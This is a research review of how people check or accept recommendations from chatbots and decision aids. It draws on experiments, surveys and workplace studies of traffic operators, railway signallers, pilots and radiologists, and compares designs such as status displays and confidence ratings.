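People who use AI chatbots can usually check an answer with a quick web search. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded how often people do this. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each page showed a chatbot's answer with links to its sources, and the answer was wrong for half of the questions. A button below the answer opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other source, and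 a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

Eighty-two people (41 per cent) visited at least one website that was not an AI tool for every one of the six questions. Another 63 (32 per cent) never did, and the remaining 54 did so for some questions. People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They visited websites slightly more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but most of the variation came from differences between people. Only 13 per cent visited no websites, used no other AI tool and asked the chatbot no follow-up questions.

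These figures may well overstate how much people check in ordinary life. Participants had installed the extension themselves and knew what it recorded, and the search button encouraged them to check. Yazan and colleagues also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, because they took this as a sign of little effort. Those people could equally have been accepting answers without checking them.

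Participants had little to gain from checking. They earned £12.50 an hour plus 10 pence for each correct answer, and 10 pence was what they were paid for about 29 seconds of work. Because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, even a check that always led to the right answer was worth making only if it took less than about 14 seconds. By that standard, the 63 people who never opened a website were not complacent, and the 82 who always did were doing more work than the bonus justified. Many may also have expected the chatbot to be right far more than half the time. Yazan and colleagues had to write five of the six questions themselves, because current chatbots could answer most of the questions that earlier ones could not.

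Searching did not help much either. People who visited more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate, although those who consulted more AI tools were slightly more accurate. When the chatbot was wrong, it gave the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a search could easily turn up the same mistake.

The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that compared people answering medical questions with and without access to an AI. Those with access looked things up less and got fewer answers right.

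#### What people say about their own checking

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) reports that 67 per cent of 153 frequent chatbot users surveyed agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Only 8.5 per cent said they rarely verify anything. These answers could be consistent with the behaviour Yazan and colleagues observed, because 68 per cent of their participants visited an ordinary website for at least one question, and someone who checks only now and then could truthfully agree with the survey's statement.

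The two studies differ on whether trust is linked to checking. Pyae found practically no correlation between trusting chatbots and checking them (0.01), whereas Yazan and colleagues found that people with more trust were much less likely to visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues measured checking better because they recorded what people did, while Pyae asked one question about checking and one about trust. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task. People who looked things up and found the chatbot wrong may have trusted it less afterward, so the link does not show that low trust made them check.

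#### Worse off than without the AI

Wrong advice from an AI can leave people worse off than no advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants. Participants could consult an AI assistant during an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Shaw and Nave varied the assistant's accuracy. Accurate advice raised people's scores, and faulty advice lowered them below those of people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

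Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, low scores do not measure scrutiny. Some people may have accepted the answer unread, while others may have thought it through and been convinced, which happens easily with this kind of puzzle. In the Berlin experiments, researchers could tell incomplete checks from failed ones only because they logged every reading students opened.

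Rewarding accuracy may not stop people from accepting recommendations without checking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit they do not know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

### What separates checking from acceptance

Experimenters have varied some of the conditions that might explain these differences, but others differ only from one study to the next.

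| Condition | Varied within one experiment? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wrong diagnoses | Yes | 4.5% instead of 20% followed a later one |
| Earlier missed alarms | Yes | No effect on the checking of diagnoses |
| Stated reliability | Yes, by Starke and Baber | Only a stated 100% clearly reduced search |
| Effort of a check | Yes, but together with the complexity of the fault | Necessary readings opened fell from 98% to 91% |
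| Ability to do the task alone | Only indirectly, through the difficulty of the task | People did not depend more on the aid when the task was harder |
| Workload and time pressure | Not separately from other conditions | Unclear |
| Instructions to check | No | Unknown |

#### Failures people have already seen

Earlier errors by the computer could explain much of the difference between the Berlin and Birmingham results. In Morar's third experiment, the computer was wrong in at least one case in five, and participants could see this in the data almost from the start. They are therefore best compared with the Berlin students who had already met a wrong diagnosis. Of those students, 4.5 per cent followed the next wrong diagnosis. Morar's participants followed at most about 16 per cent of the computer's wrong recommendations, so the two results are compatible.

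The much higher Berlin figures come from the first time an aid misdiagnosed a fault after a series of correct diagnoses. Morar did not measure this, because participants met wrong recommendations throughout. An operator with a very reliable system may work for weeks before it makes a mistake, so she is more like a Berlin student before the first failure.

Hearing that a system can fail seems to have much less effect than seeing it fail. Bahner and colleagues warned all their students that the aid could fail, yet most of those who had never experienced a missed alarm overlooked the first one. Starke and Baber told people exactly how reliable the system was, and those told 80 or 90 per cent kept searching for evidence. But Bahner and colleagues described their aid only as highly reliable but not perfect, and the tasks were very different. None of these experiments compared telling people a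 reliability figure with letting them learn the same reliability from experience.

#### The effort of a check

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when a check needed only two. This fell to 93.1 per cent when a check needed three or four, and to 91.1 per cent when students also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart. Students with the most automated aid skipped these interventions more often than the other students. The harder checks were for more complex faults, so effort may not be the only reason for the drop. People in the fraud detection experiment by Howes and colleagues also looked at fewer cues when they had to click and wait for each one.

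Across studies, the effort of accessing the data explains little about whether people check recommendations. The Berlin students had to click on every reading and still opened nearly all the necessary ones, while a third of Yazan and colleagues' participants never visited an ordinary website, although a search was one click away. Morar likewise concludes that the effort of access alone does not explain whether people look for more information, and that the display's appearance can matter more. Checking a chatbot's answer can take more effort after the click, though, because the user may have to read several conflicting web pages, while the Berlin students only had to read a number.

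#### Instructions

In the second Berlin experiment, the researchers warned students to always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it, according to an earlier report by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), *Misuse of automation*. Students in the other Berlin experiments heard similar warnings, and people in Morar's first experiment also received instructions on what to check. None of these experiments included a group without such instructions, so nobody knows how much of the checking the instructions caused.

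Students in the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments may have done much of their checking because they had to. A wrong repair order lost a student at least the minute that a repair takes. If she lost only that minute, and one diagnosis in 19 was wrong, even a perfect check saved her about three seconds on average, less than the time it takes to open two to four readings. She might have valued the crew's air supply more highly, or expected more failures. But a student who checks mainly because she has to might well open every reading without giving it much attention. Manzey and colleagues similarly suggest that the students who looked at readings without taking them in kept up the checks they had learned in training but no longer gave them their attention.

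#### Workload and time pressure

All the Berlin students had two other tasks, whereas Morar's participants had none. This fits the usual view that people become complacent when they have several things to do at once, and the extra tasks may have made students readier to leave the diagnosis to the aid. But the extra tasks alone were not enough to cause the mistake, because 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, even though they had the same tasks and rated their workload higher.

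The evidence on time pressure is weaker still. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students with the most automated aid could confirm a diagnosis at once and took about 21 seconds to do so, compared with 28 seconds for students with the other two versions. In an older experiment by Lorenz and others, which Manzey and colleagues describe, a similar aid waited for a fixed time before acting so that people could veto it. People with that aid spent more time cross-checking than those with a less automated one, perhaps because hurrying would not have saved them any time. However, the participants also improved a great deal with practice, which makes the result hard to interpret.

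#### Being able to do the task

Knowing how to do a task does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. The Berlin students had passed a knowledge test, and the results of the group without an aid show that they could diagnose the critical fault. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who knew more about chatbots and AI got more of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong.

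Lack of skill can still make checking impossible. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, quotes one who used AI to program a project's database and backend, which the student had never attempted before. The AI changed so many things at once that the student could not tell whether it was on the right track, and it never produced what the student wanted. This is one person's account, but it describes a user who could not have checked the work even with plenty of time.

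Morar's participants could not check a recommendation without working out their own answer, but the Berlin students could, and this difference may matter more than skill. Morar's rule was so simple that anyone who looked at the graph ended up with an answer to compare with the computer's. A Berlin student could check the aid's diagnosis by opening the few readings that should fit it. She already knew what those readings should show, which could explain why three students remembered a normal nitrogen flow that was never on the screen. This explanation rests on a comparison between studies, because no experimenter has varied whether people form their own answer while they check.

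## Observation and interviews in control rooms and other workplaces

Participants in the experiments checked recommendations because they wanted to be right or because a researcher had told them to. People at work often also check because confirming reports is part of their job. Traffic operators confirm reports from drivers, police officers and colleagues as well as from machines. An operator who checks a computer's output may therefore be treating it like any other report, whatever she thinks of the computer.

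### Where operators looked in a live control room

Starke, Baber and colleagues (2017), in *Workflows and individual differences during visually guided routine tasks*, recorded the eye movements of five of the six operators at DIR Centre-Est, the Grenoble control room that worked with SPEEDD. All five had worked there for at least five years. One spent 15 minutes dealing with a broken-down lorry that was causing congestion near an exit, and another spent six minutes dealing with a broken-down motorbike near a slip road. The other three responded to a pretend phone call about an object in the road, because the researchers could not feed a recorded incident into a working control room.

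Each operator had five monitors within arm's reach. One showed the incident log, a form with menus and text boxes for recording each incident. Others showed a schematic map of the roads and the picture from a camera that the operator could choose, turn and zoom. About five metres away, operators could see eight more camera pictures that they could control and a large projection of 16 that they could not control.

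All the operators looked at the log often, and it received between 19 and 30 per cent of their looks. They differed much more in how they examined the traffic. One used the camera picture on the desk and hardly glanced at the bank of eight, while the others relied more on the bank. One operator spent 24 per cent of the time looking at the map, compared with 7 per cent or less for the others. Both of these operators were doing the simulated task, so the type of incident does not explain their habits.

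A typical look lasted one to four seconds. No operator followed a fixed sequence, but their looking was not random either, because in the four shorter sessions they moved their gaze directly between only 18 to 33 per cent of the possible pairs of places. The log and the desk, where they took notes, had the most links to other places, and a typical operator looked back and forth between each of these and six others. This pattern fits a job in which the operator gathers a little information, writes it down and looks for more. Air traffic control trainees, by contrast, learn a set pattern for scanning their displays.

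The study is good evidence that experienced operators consult several sources even for a routine incident, but weaker evidence of why they do so. An operator may look at a camera to find an incident, to confirm a report of it or to watch the traffic afterwards, and an eye tracker records all three as the same look. Starke and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made a mistake or vary how reliable the reports were. They also saw only routine work. Canudas de Wit and colleagues, who used the same sessions to draw up SPEEDD's user requirements, report that the operators would have asked the observers to leave if a critical incident had occurred.

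### Confirmation as a step in the procedure

Starke and colleagues drew on these recordings and on discussions with operators, managers and staff at other control centres to divide the response to an incident into seven steps.

| Step | What the operator does | How she may confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive notification | Takes a call, radio message or automatic alert and opens a log entry | Makes sure the source is credible, or looks at a camera |
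| Determine type | Chooses a category, such as accident, congestion, obstacle or road works | Asks a colleague at the scene, or looks at a camera |
| Determine location | Records the position and the nearest exit | Looks at a camera, sometimes after consulting the map |
| Determine impact | Judges the effect on safety and traffic | Looks at a camera, or asks for more information |
| Initiate response | Changes road signs, restricts access or sends help | No separate check |
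| Monitor drivers | Sees whether they obey the signs and whether the incident is over | Looks at a camera |
| Close the log | Ends the entry | Relies on the previous step |

The steps overlap in practice. For example, the operator who dealt with the lorry had to know roughly where it was before choosing a camera, then used the camera and talked by radio with a colleague at the scene to find out whether the lorry was blocking the road.

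Confirmation by camera is common but not universal. Canudas de Wit and colleagues describe six sessions, one more than the later article, because one operator also did the simulated task after a live incident. In four sessions, operators found the incident on camera and took its location from there. In the other two, they worked out the likely location from the map, then confirmed it on camera. But in one of the researchers' example sequences for this step, the operator uses no camera and copies the location from notes into the log.

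The operators received something like a recommendation only in the fifth step. After an operator enters the type of incident, the log software suggests a response, and she can accept it or choose another. In one example sequence, she accepts the suggestion and passes the response on with no check in between. By then, however, she has already confirmed what has happened and where, so she has good grounds for judging whether the suggestion makes sense. Neither account includes how often operators accepted these suggestions, which would have been the most direct evidence of how they treat a computer's advice.

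Guidance for traffic centres elsewhere also includes confirming incidents. Guin's 2004 doctoral thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *An Incident Detection Algorithm Based on a Discrete State Propagation Model*, describes incident management as detecting and verifying incidents, assessing their severity, and then choosing a response. Kimley-Horn's list of requirements for American traffic management centres, *TMC Incident Detection Functional Area*, includes collecting traffic data and camera images "to detect and verify incidents".

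#### Acting before the facts are certain

Confirming an incident takes time, and the delay can be expensive. Guin cites a study in which Atlanta's traffic management system cut the average length of an incident from 64 minutes to 41 and saved an estimated $44.6 million in 1997, or about $1.9 million for each minute. If confirming every incident delayed the response, and so lengthened each incident, by a minute, it would cost the city roughly that much a year.

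In some control rooms, operators limit this loss by matching their response to how much they know. Aittoniemi (2016), in *Human factors in traffic management operations*, interviewed six traffic management staff, two each from Finland, the Netherlands and the UK. The British interviewees said that after an unconfirmed report from a roadside phone, operators set only a speed limit and a warning sign until they know more. In the Netherlands, operators who see an incident on camera can close lanes straight away, but those who have only heard about it check first, and road inspectors then drive to the scene. Finnish operators publish a first notice when the emergency response centre tells them of an accident, and close lanes or lower speed limits after they hear more from the rescue services.

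The British practice fits the rule for when a check is worth the effort. An unnecessary speed limit slows drivers only slightly until the operator removes it, so she can set one at once. Closing the wrong lane could cause a long queue and leave the real obstacle in live traffic. This mistake is realistic because, according to the British interviewees, callers often do not know exactly where they are. Six interviews cannot establish how consistently operators in three countries follow these practices, but they do show that an operator can act on part of a report while she checks the rest.

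#### What the operators needed from SPEEDD

Canudas de Wit and colleagues expected operators to check SPEEDD's output in much the same way. They wrote that the operator would want to check a location given by a sensor against camera footage or a verbal report. If the system classified an incident, she would need a way to choose another category or ask for an explanation. She should also be able to "challenge or negotiate" a suggested response. Morar's "challenge" button later gave participants a simple version of this.

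The researchers wrote these requirements in July 2014, six months into the project, when the Grenoble operators had no experience of SPEEDD's recommendations. The operators therefore cannot have learned to check from its errors. More likely, they would check a new source because they were already used to confirming reports from callers and colleagues. But the requirements are the researchers' interpretation of what they saw and heard, and the operators might have behaved differently once they had a system that was nearly always right.

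Rules can also keep people checking when they have no doubts. In Aittoniemi's interviews, the Dutch staff said that operators are always safe if they follow the guidelines and have to justify departing from them. Where the guidelines call for confirmation, an operator who skips it takes a personal risk even if the report is almost certainly true. Saving that time would mostly benefit drivers, but she would bear much of the blame for a mistake. Checking may therefore be sensible for her even when it looks excessive in terms of traffic delay alone.

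### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms from automatic incident detection give operators a further reason to check. A typical system analyses readings from road sensors and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like an accident or a stopped vehicle. Guin surveyed North American traffic management centres to find out why so few used these systems. Of 39 centres, 32 replied, and just over half of the respondents could decide their centre's policy on incident detection. Respondents generally agreed that too many false alarms were the main obstacle. Guin also cites earlier studies that found many centres had switched the alarms off or ignored them.

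The respondents did want better detection. *Traffic Management Center Use of Incident Detection Algorithms* (Williams and Guin, 2007) reports that, in the same survey, 70 per cent considered their current methods insufficient and another 20 per cent expected them to become so. In Guin's account, 81 per cent thought that even a reliable algorithm would complement other methods, such as phone calls and operators watching cameras, rather than replace them.

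A system can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because it makes many judgements and incidents are rare. On Grenoble's South Ring, for example, sensors send a reading from each of 19 points every 15 seconds, which makes 109,440 readings a day.

The number of incidents is harder to estimate. Guin cites rates of 20 to 200 per million vehicle-miles. If 50,000 vehicles a day drove the full 12 kilometres (about 7.5 miles), there would be about 7 to 75 incidents a day. Suppose there are ten, and the detector catches nine, raising one alarm for each. The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector mistakes an ordinary reading for an incident.

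| Ordinary readings that set off an alarm | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,094 | 9 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 109 | 9 | 7.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 9 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 9 | 89% |

The share of true alarms is the number of true alarms divided by all alarms. If a detector classifies 99.9 per cent of ordinary readings correctly, 12 of every 13 alarms it raises are false. For nine in ten to be true, it can make only about one mistake in 100,000 readings. The table treats every reading as a separate chance of a false alarm and ignores the small share of readings taken during incidents. In practice, one odd burst of traffic might set off several alarms in a row. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring a pattern to last for several readings, but this also delays every true alarm.

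With the 99.9 per cent detector, an operator who sent a patrol to every alarm would waste 109 journeys a day. Checking a camera first is clearly better, but at 30 seconds a look, she would spend about an hour a day on the 118 alarms to find nine incidents.

Whether that hour is worthwhile depends on how soon she would have heard about the incidents anyway. Guin's respondents said that detecting an incident by mobile phone took four and a half minutes on average, so an alarm might alert her only a few minutes sooner. Switching off such a detector could therefore be a reasonable choice for a centre, although it looks like disuse. There is more reason to keep it at night or on quiet roads, when it may be a long time before anyone calls.

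These surveys are old, and the detectors have changed since. *Preliminary Investigation*, a review for California's transport department (Caltrans), cites a 2012 conference paper that still attributed the limited use of automatic detection to false alarms and the difficulty of calibrating the software. A centre with a better detector would move down the table.

### Railway signallers and a system that does not wait

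A traffic operator with decision support can leave a recommendation on the screen while she checks it. Signallers on parts of the British railway can't do this, because their system acts without their approval. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set routes for trains and determines which goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict what it will do in order to check it. A signaller who expects a poor decision has to set a different route first or block ARS from acting on that section of track.

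Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers in four control centres, three of them twice. All had used ARS for at least five years. Each observation lasted 90 minutes in the late afternoon, and every five seconds the observer noted what the signaller was doing.

On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring the screens and 9 per cent intervening. Another 22 per cent was quiet time, in which they read, chatted or made tea, and most of the rest went on planning and communication. Monitoring ranged from 16 to 73 per cent and quiet time from 4 to 66 per cent. But nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes, and the signaller chose not to use ARS in only one of the 24 observations.

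Signallers sometimes sat up and watched closely, typically for 13 seconds at a time, and sometimes leaned back and watched for longer. They often intervened after a relaxed spell, so they must have been following the trains during it. An observer who counted only close attention would have underestimated how much they were checking.

#### Trust, understanding and intervention

The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues compared those who did the most of each activity with those who did the least, allowing for differences between workstations. Signallers who monitored more did not report less trust in the system. This would be expected if they saw monitoring as part of the job, but the comparison included only 14 people and could easily have missed a moderate link between monitoring and trust.

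The signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, in contrast to the laboratory findings.

The data support only part of this conclusion. All the signallers used the same system, so its actual reliability could not explain why some intervened more than others. They also all agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, so their answers on that point could not distinguish those who intervened more from those who intervened less. Reliability might have mattered a great deal if they had used a version that made twice as many mistakes.

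With 19 statements and three activities, Balfe and colleagues made 57 comparisons, and about three would probably have looked significant by chance. They found nine significant differences, so some are likely to be real, but it is hard to say which ones.

Understanding ARS could reduce intervention, because signallers who can predict what it will do know when it needs no help. Without that understanding, they may set routes early to be safe. But signallers who intervene a lot, perhaps because of a difficult shift, may also come to see the system as unpredictable. One signaller intervened much more on one day than on another, at the same workstation and with trains running smoothly both times, so intervention does not depend only on a person's settled opinion of ARS.

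Balfe and colleagues go too far in counting interventions as disuse of the automation, because they did not measure whether the interventions made trains more or less punctual. Most signallers thought they were more competent than ARS, and they strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. If the signallers were right, at least some of their interventions were better than what ARS would have done.

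Earlier interviews with signallers had suggested that automation reduced their physical work but may have increased their mental work. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested this in a simulator with experienced signallers, who worked with ARS, with a simpler system that sent trains along preset paths, or with neither. The more automation the signallers had, the lower they rated their workload, in both normal and disrupted running, so checking ARS seems to have been less work for them than setting the routes themselves.

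### Pilots and air traffic controllers

A collision alert in the air leaves much less time for confirmation. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 250 metres per second, get five kilometres closer in ten seconds. A pilot who spends those ten seconds looking for the other aircraft has less room left to avoid it, and cloud or darkness may hide it even when the alert is correct. It is usually safer to act first and look afterwards, as the British traffic operators do with their warning signs.

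There is less evidence on what pilots do with such alerts than on what they think of them. Balfe and colleagues' article on trust describes a study of test pilots who flew with a prototype collision avoidance system. The pilots' trust depended on the system's false alarm rate, performance and transparency, and on how familiar they were with the manoeuvre. The researchers did not examine how trust affected the pilots' use of the system, so the study does not show whether a distrustful pilot would look for the danger before responding.

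*Impact of Automation* summarises two other studies that relate more closely to checking. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of experienced pilots in a simulator and found that they monitored the automation's settings less than basic flight information such as speed and height. Like the Grenoble operators, the pilots seem to have paid more attention to the state of the world than to information about what the machine was doing. Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance only when it found every conflict, which suggests that experience alone did not enable them to use an imperfect aid well.

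### Radiologists who question AI results

Radiologists have more time than pilots and more data than signallers, but they do not always use that time and data to check a computer's recommendation. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in 2019 observing 40 radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. In each department, radiologists made their own judgement before opening an AI tool's result. Regulatory guidelines required this order for the lung and breast cancer tools.

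The AI result disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, and none of the tools gave reasons. How the radiologists responded depended on the department.

| Diagnosis | What radiologists could consult | Workload | Usual response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Detailed CT scans from several angles, and earlier scans | High | Examined the marked spots and often changed their opinion |
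| Breast cancer | Mammograms, earlier images and sometimes ultrasound | More than 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Looked briefly and dismissed the result |
| Bone age | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | Seven or eight a day among 40 to 50 other cases | Looked again at the same images and kept their opinion |

The lung tool drew circles around possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Radiologists zoomed in on each circle, changed the contrast and scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule stops abruptly, so a few seconds of scrolling could often show which of the two the tool had circled. One radiologist examined three circles around spots he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool failed to load, another radiologist called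 a technician and put the case aside while she waited.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI. The radiologists could check whether a mark was right even though they could not find out why the tool had made it. People therefore do not always need an explanation to check a result, provided they have another way to test it.

The breast radiologists had several kinds of image but little time, and they had usually already considered the tissue that the tool marked. They said the tool picked up harmless scars and calcium deposits. They dismissed many of its marks as false positives, probably in part because most patients who have a mammogram do not have cancer.

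The radiologists also gave little weight to the absence of a mark. If a spot worried a radiologist, she could not justify skipping the biopsy on the grounds that the tool had not marked it. In one case, a radiologist ordered more images of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague who examined them judged it harmless. Following the tool might have spared that patient a second visit. But if a tool can only add tests, its users are bound to see it as extra work.

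To estimate bone age, radiologists compared the X-ray with a book of standard pictures one year apart, while the tool gave an age in years and months. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9, but the tool put him close to 10. She went back over the same X-ray and book and kept her answer. She had no independent evidence to consult, so her second look could do little more than repeat the first. In published tests, the tool had matched specialists' judgements of whether bone age was normal in over 95 per cent of cases, but she could not tell from this whether she or the tool was right about this boy.

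#### What the comparison can establish

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the differences between departments: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much information their images contained. All three fit the theory that people check when a check is quick and likely to change the decision. But the departments also differed in the disease they looked for, the tool they used and the mistakes it made, so three departments are too few to show which differences mattered.

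The study also cannot show that interrogating the AI led to better diagnoses, because the researchers did not have the patients' long-term results. The lung radiologists felt more certain after examining the marks, but people can become more certain without becoming more accurate. The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of what their tool marked.

AI tools have improved since 2019, and Knowable Magazine reports that they now match or exceed human radiologists. If so, ignoring them would lose more than it did at the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied. Carefully questioning the AI could also do harm if radiologists then gave their own opinion too much weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did with a good aid. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the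 AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says the profession is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol propose giving AI and radiologists clearly separate roles.

### What people report and what they do

Simple measures of use can be misleading in these workplaces. All the radiologists opened the AI results, so a log of clicks would have shown near-universal use in all three departments, but radiologists in two of them rarely changed a diagnosis because of the tool. A traffic centre can have detection software but keep its alarms switched off, and a signaller may be following every train while leaning back in a chair.

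Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Among the signallers, reported trust was related to how often they intervened but not to how much they monitored, so a manager could not have told from the trust ratings who was watching the screens. Aittoniemi's interviewees described how operators handle an unconfirmed report, but nobody compared their descriptions with records of real incidents. People who explain their job to a researcher tend to describe the procedure, and they may skip parts of it when they are busy.

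Pyae asked chatbot users whether they check answers, and Yazan and colleagues recorded what chatbot users looked up. The studies had different participants, and neither was about people at work, so comparing them cannot show how far workers' reports of checking differ from what they do.

A survey of workers would be more informative if it asked how many of the last ten AI results they had checked and which sources they had used. The researchers could then compare the answers with a log of what the workers had opened. They would also need to count checks that the log doesn't record, such as glancing at a camera picture across the room or asking a colleague.

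## Tests of designs that change how people check

The lung radiologists could test an AI tool's marks against neighbouring slices of the scan, while those who estimated bone age could only look at the same X-ray again. Designers can influence how much information people have for checking a recommendation by changing what the system shows, when it shows it and how quickly people can test it. Lawmakers or employers can also require people to confirm a result before they act. Most experiments on such changes tested small groups in simulators. Some designs helped people when the system was right but left them worse off when it was wrong.

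### Showing the situation or recommending an action

A status display describes the situation ("ice on the tail"), while a command display recommends an action ("raise the nose"). In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, a status display automates the analysis but leaves the person to choose the action. The hope is that while deciding what to do, she will notice if the description does not fit what she sees or feels.

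Crocoll and Coury, in *Status or Recommendation* (1990), compared status information with recommendations in a simulated air-defence task. Both helped participants about equally when correct, but wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status information did.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, found much the same among commercial pilots dealing with ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose for a wing stall and raises it for a tailplane stall. Pilots have trouble telling the two stalls apart. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the wider project, report that 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots surveyed relied mainly on looking for ice, although they cannot see the tailplane.

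Each of the 27 pilots in the experiment flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time. When it was right, pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots without one, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.

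The status display therefore reduced the harm from wrong information but did not remove it, possibly because a pilot who believes the ice is on the tail has little left to decide. If so, a status display should protect people better where the description leaves several reasonable actions open. It should help less on a ramp under Morar's simple rule, where "long queue, slow light" is almost the same message as "raise the rate".

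Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even if it risks a wrong action in some cases. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious.

A system can also give information throughout a decision instead of a verdict at one moment. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared this "continuous support" with recommendations in a study of 32 professional pilots who had to consider diverting to another airport. Continuous support helped pilots reason forwards from the situation to a decision and think more about matters the system did not cover. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations.

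In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) tested a chatbot that made no recommendation. People chose between two options by uncovering facts about each, one at a time. They could make notes and ask the chatbot to summarise them, either as the gist or with the details preserved. In two experiments with 54 people each, those with the chatbot made more accurate choices than those without it, especially when the usefulness of the facts followed no predictable pattern. Detailed summaries led people to search more widely. People with gist summaries seemed less inclined to search too long, though this was only a descriptive pattern. The chatbot also asked people what they still needed to know, so the summaries may not be the only cause of the improvement.

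### Showing how confident the system is

An operator cannot tell from an average reliability figure which recommendations to doubt, but might be able to from a confidence rating for each one. Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time overall. Half of its recommendations are rated high, and 95 per cent of those are right, compared with 65 per cent of the half rated low. As in the earlier example, the operator catches nine in ten errors and wrongly rejects one in twenty correct recommendations.

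| What the operator checks | Checks per 100 | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Everything | 100 | 6 |
| Only recommendations with a low rating | 50 | 5.9 |
| The same, but the ratings are meaningless | 50 | 13 |

With good ratings, a person can check half as much without making more mistakes than before. If the ratings are meaningless and the person still trusts them, the number of mistakes more than doubles.

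McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such ratings with the same kind of icing aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated ratings of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Being willing to reverse a decision matters in traffic control too, because an operator can undo a metering rate that makes the queue worse.

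Bartlett and McCarley's participants, by contrast, seem to have ignored the ratings they received. They had to interpret an unfamiliar scale, and each trial ended as soon as they answered. The pilots had time to see whether their response was working, and a drop in the aid's confidence may have prompted them to reconsider. But the experiments differed in so many ways that this explanation is only a guess.

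Telling people a system's average reliability can help if the average applies to the right kind of message. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), studied a device that soldiers use to identify friendly forces. It cannot recognise anyone without a working transponder, so "unknown" may mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend. In a simulation with 24 participants, half knew how reliable the device was, and they adjusted their readiness to shoot to its reliability better than those who had to work it out. Disclosing a figure does not always have this effect. In Starke and Baber's fraud experiment, telling people that the system was 80 or 90 per cent reliable changed little.

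#### When the system is sure and wrong

A rating can reflect only the sources of error that the system can detect, so corrupt data can lead to the confident mistakes that Morar warned about. If a sensor wrongly reports an empty ramp, the program may give a high rating to its recommendation to lower the rate. That rating would then discourage the operator from checking a recommendation that she should check.

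In the icing project's simulations, the neural network misjudged the severity of the ice by more than 1 per cent of the reference level in only 0.31 per cent of moments. Bragg and colleagues attributed this mainly to an accurate model of the forces on the aircraft's control surfaces, and warned that such accuracy might not be achievable in practice. Without measurements of those forces, the network did clearly worse, although large errors remained rare. A confidence rating tuned on the first set of simulations would probably have been too high in a real aircraft.

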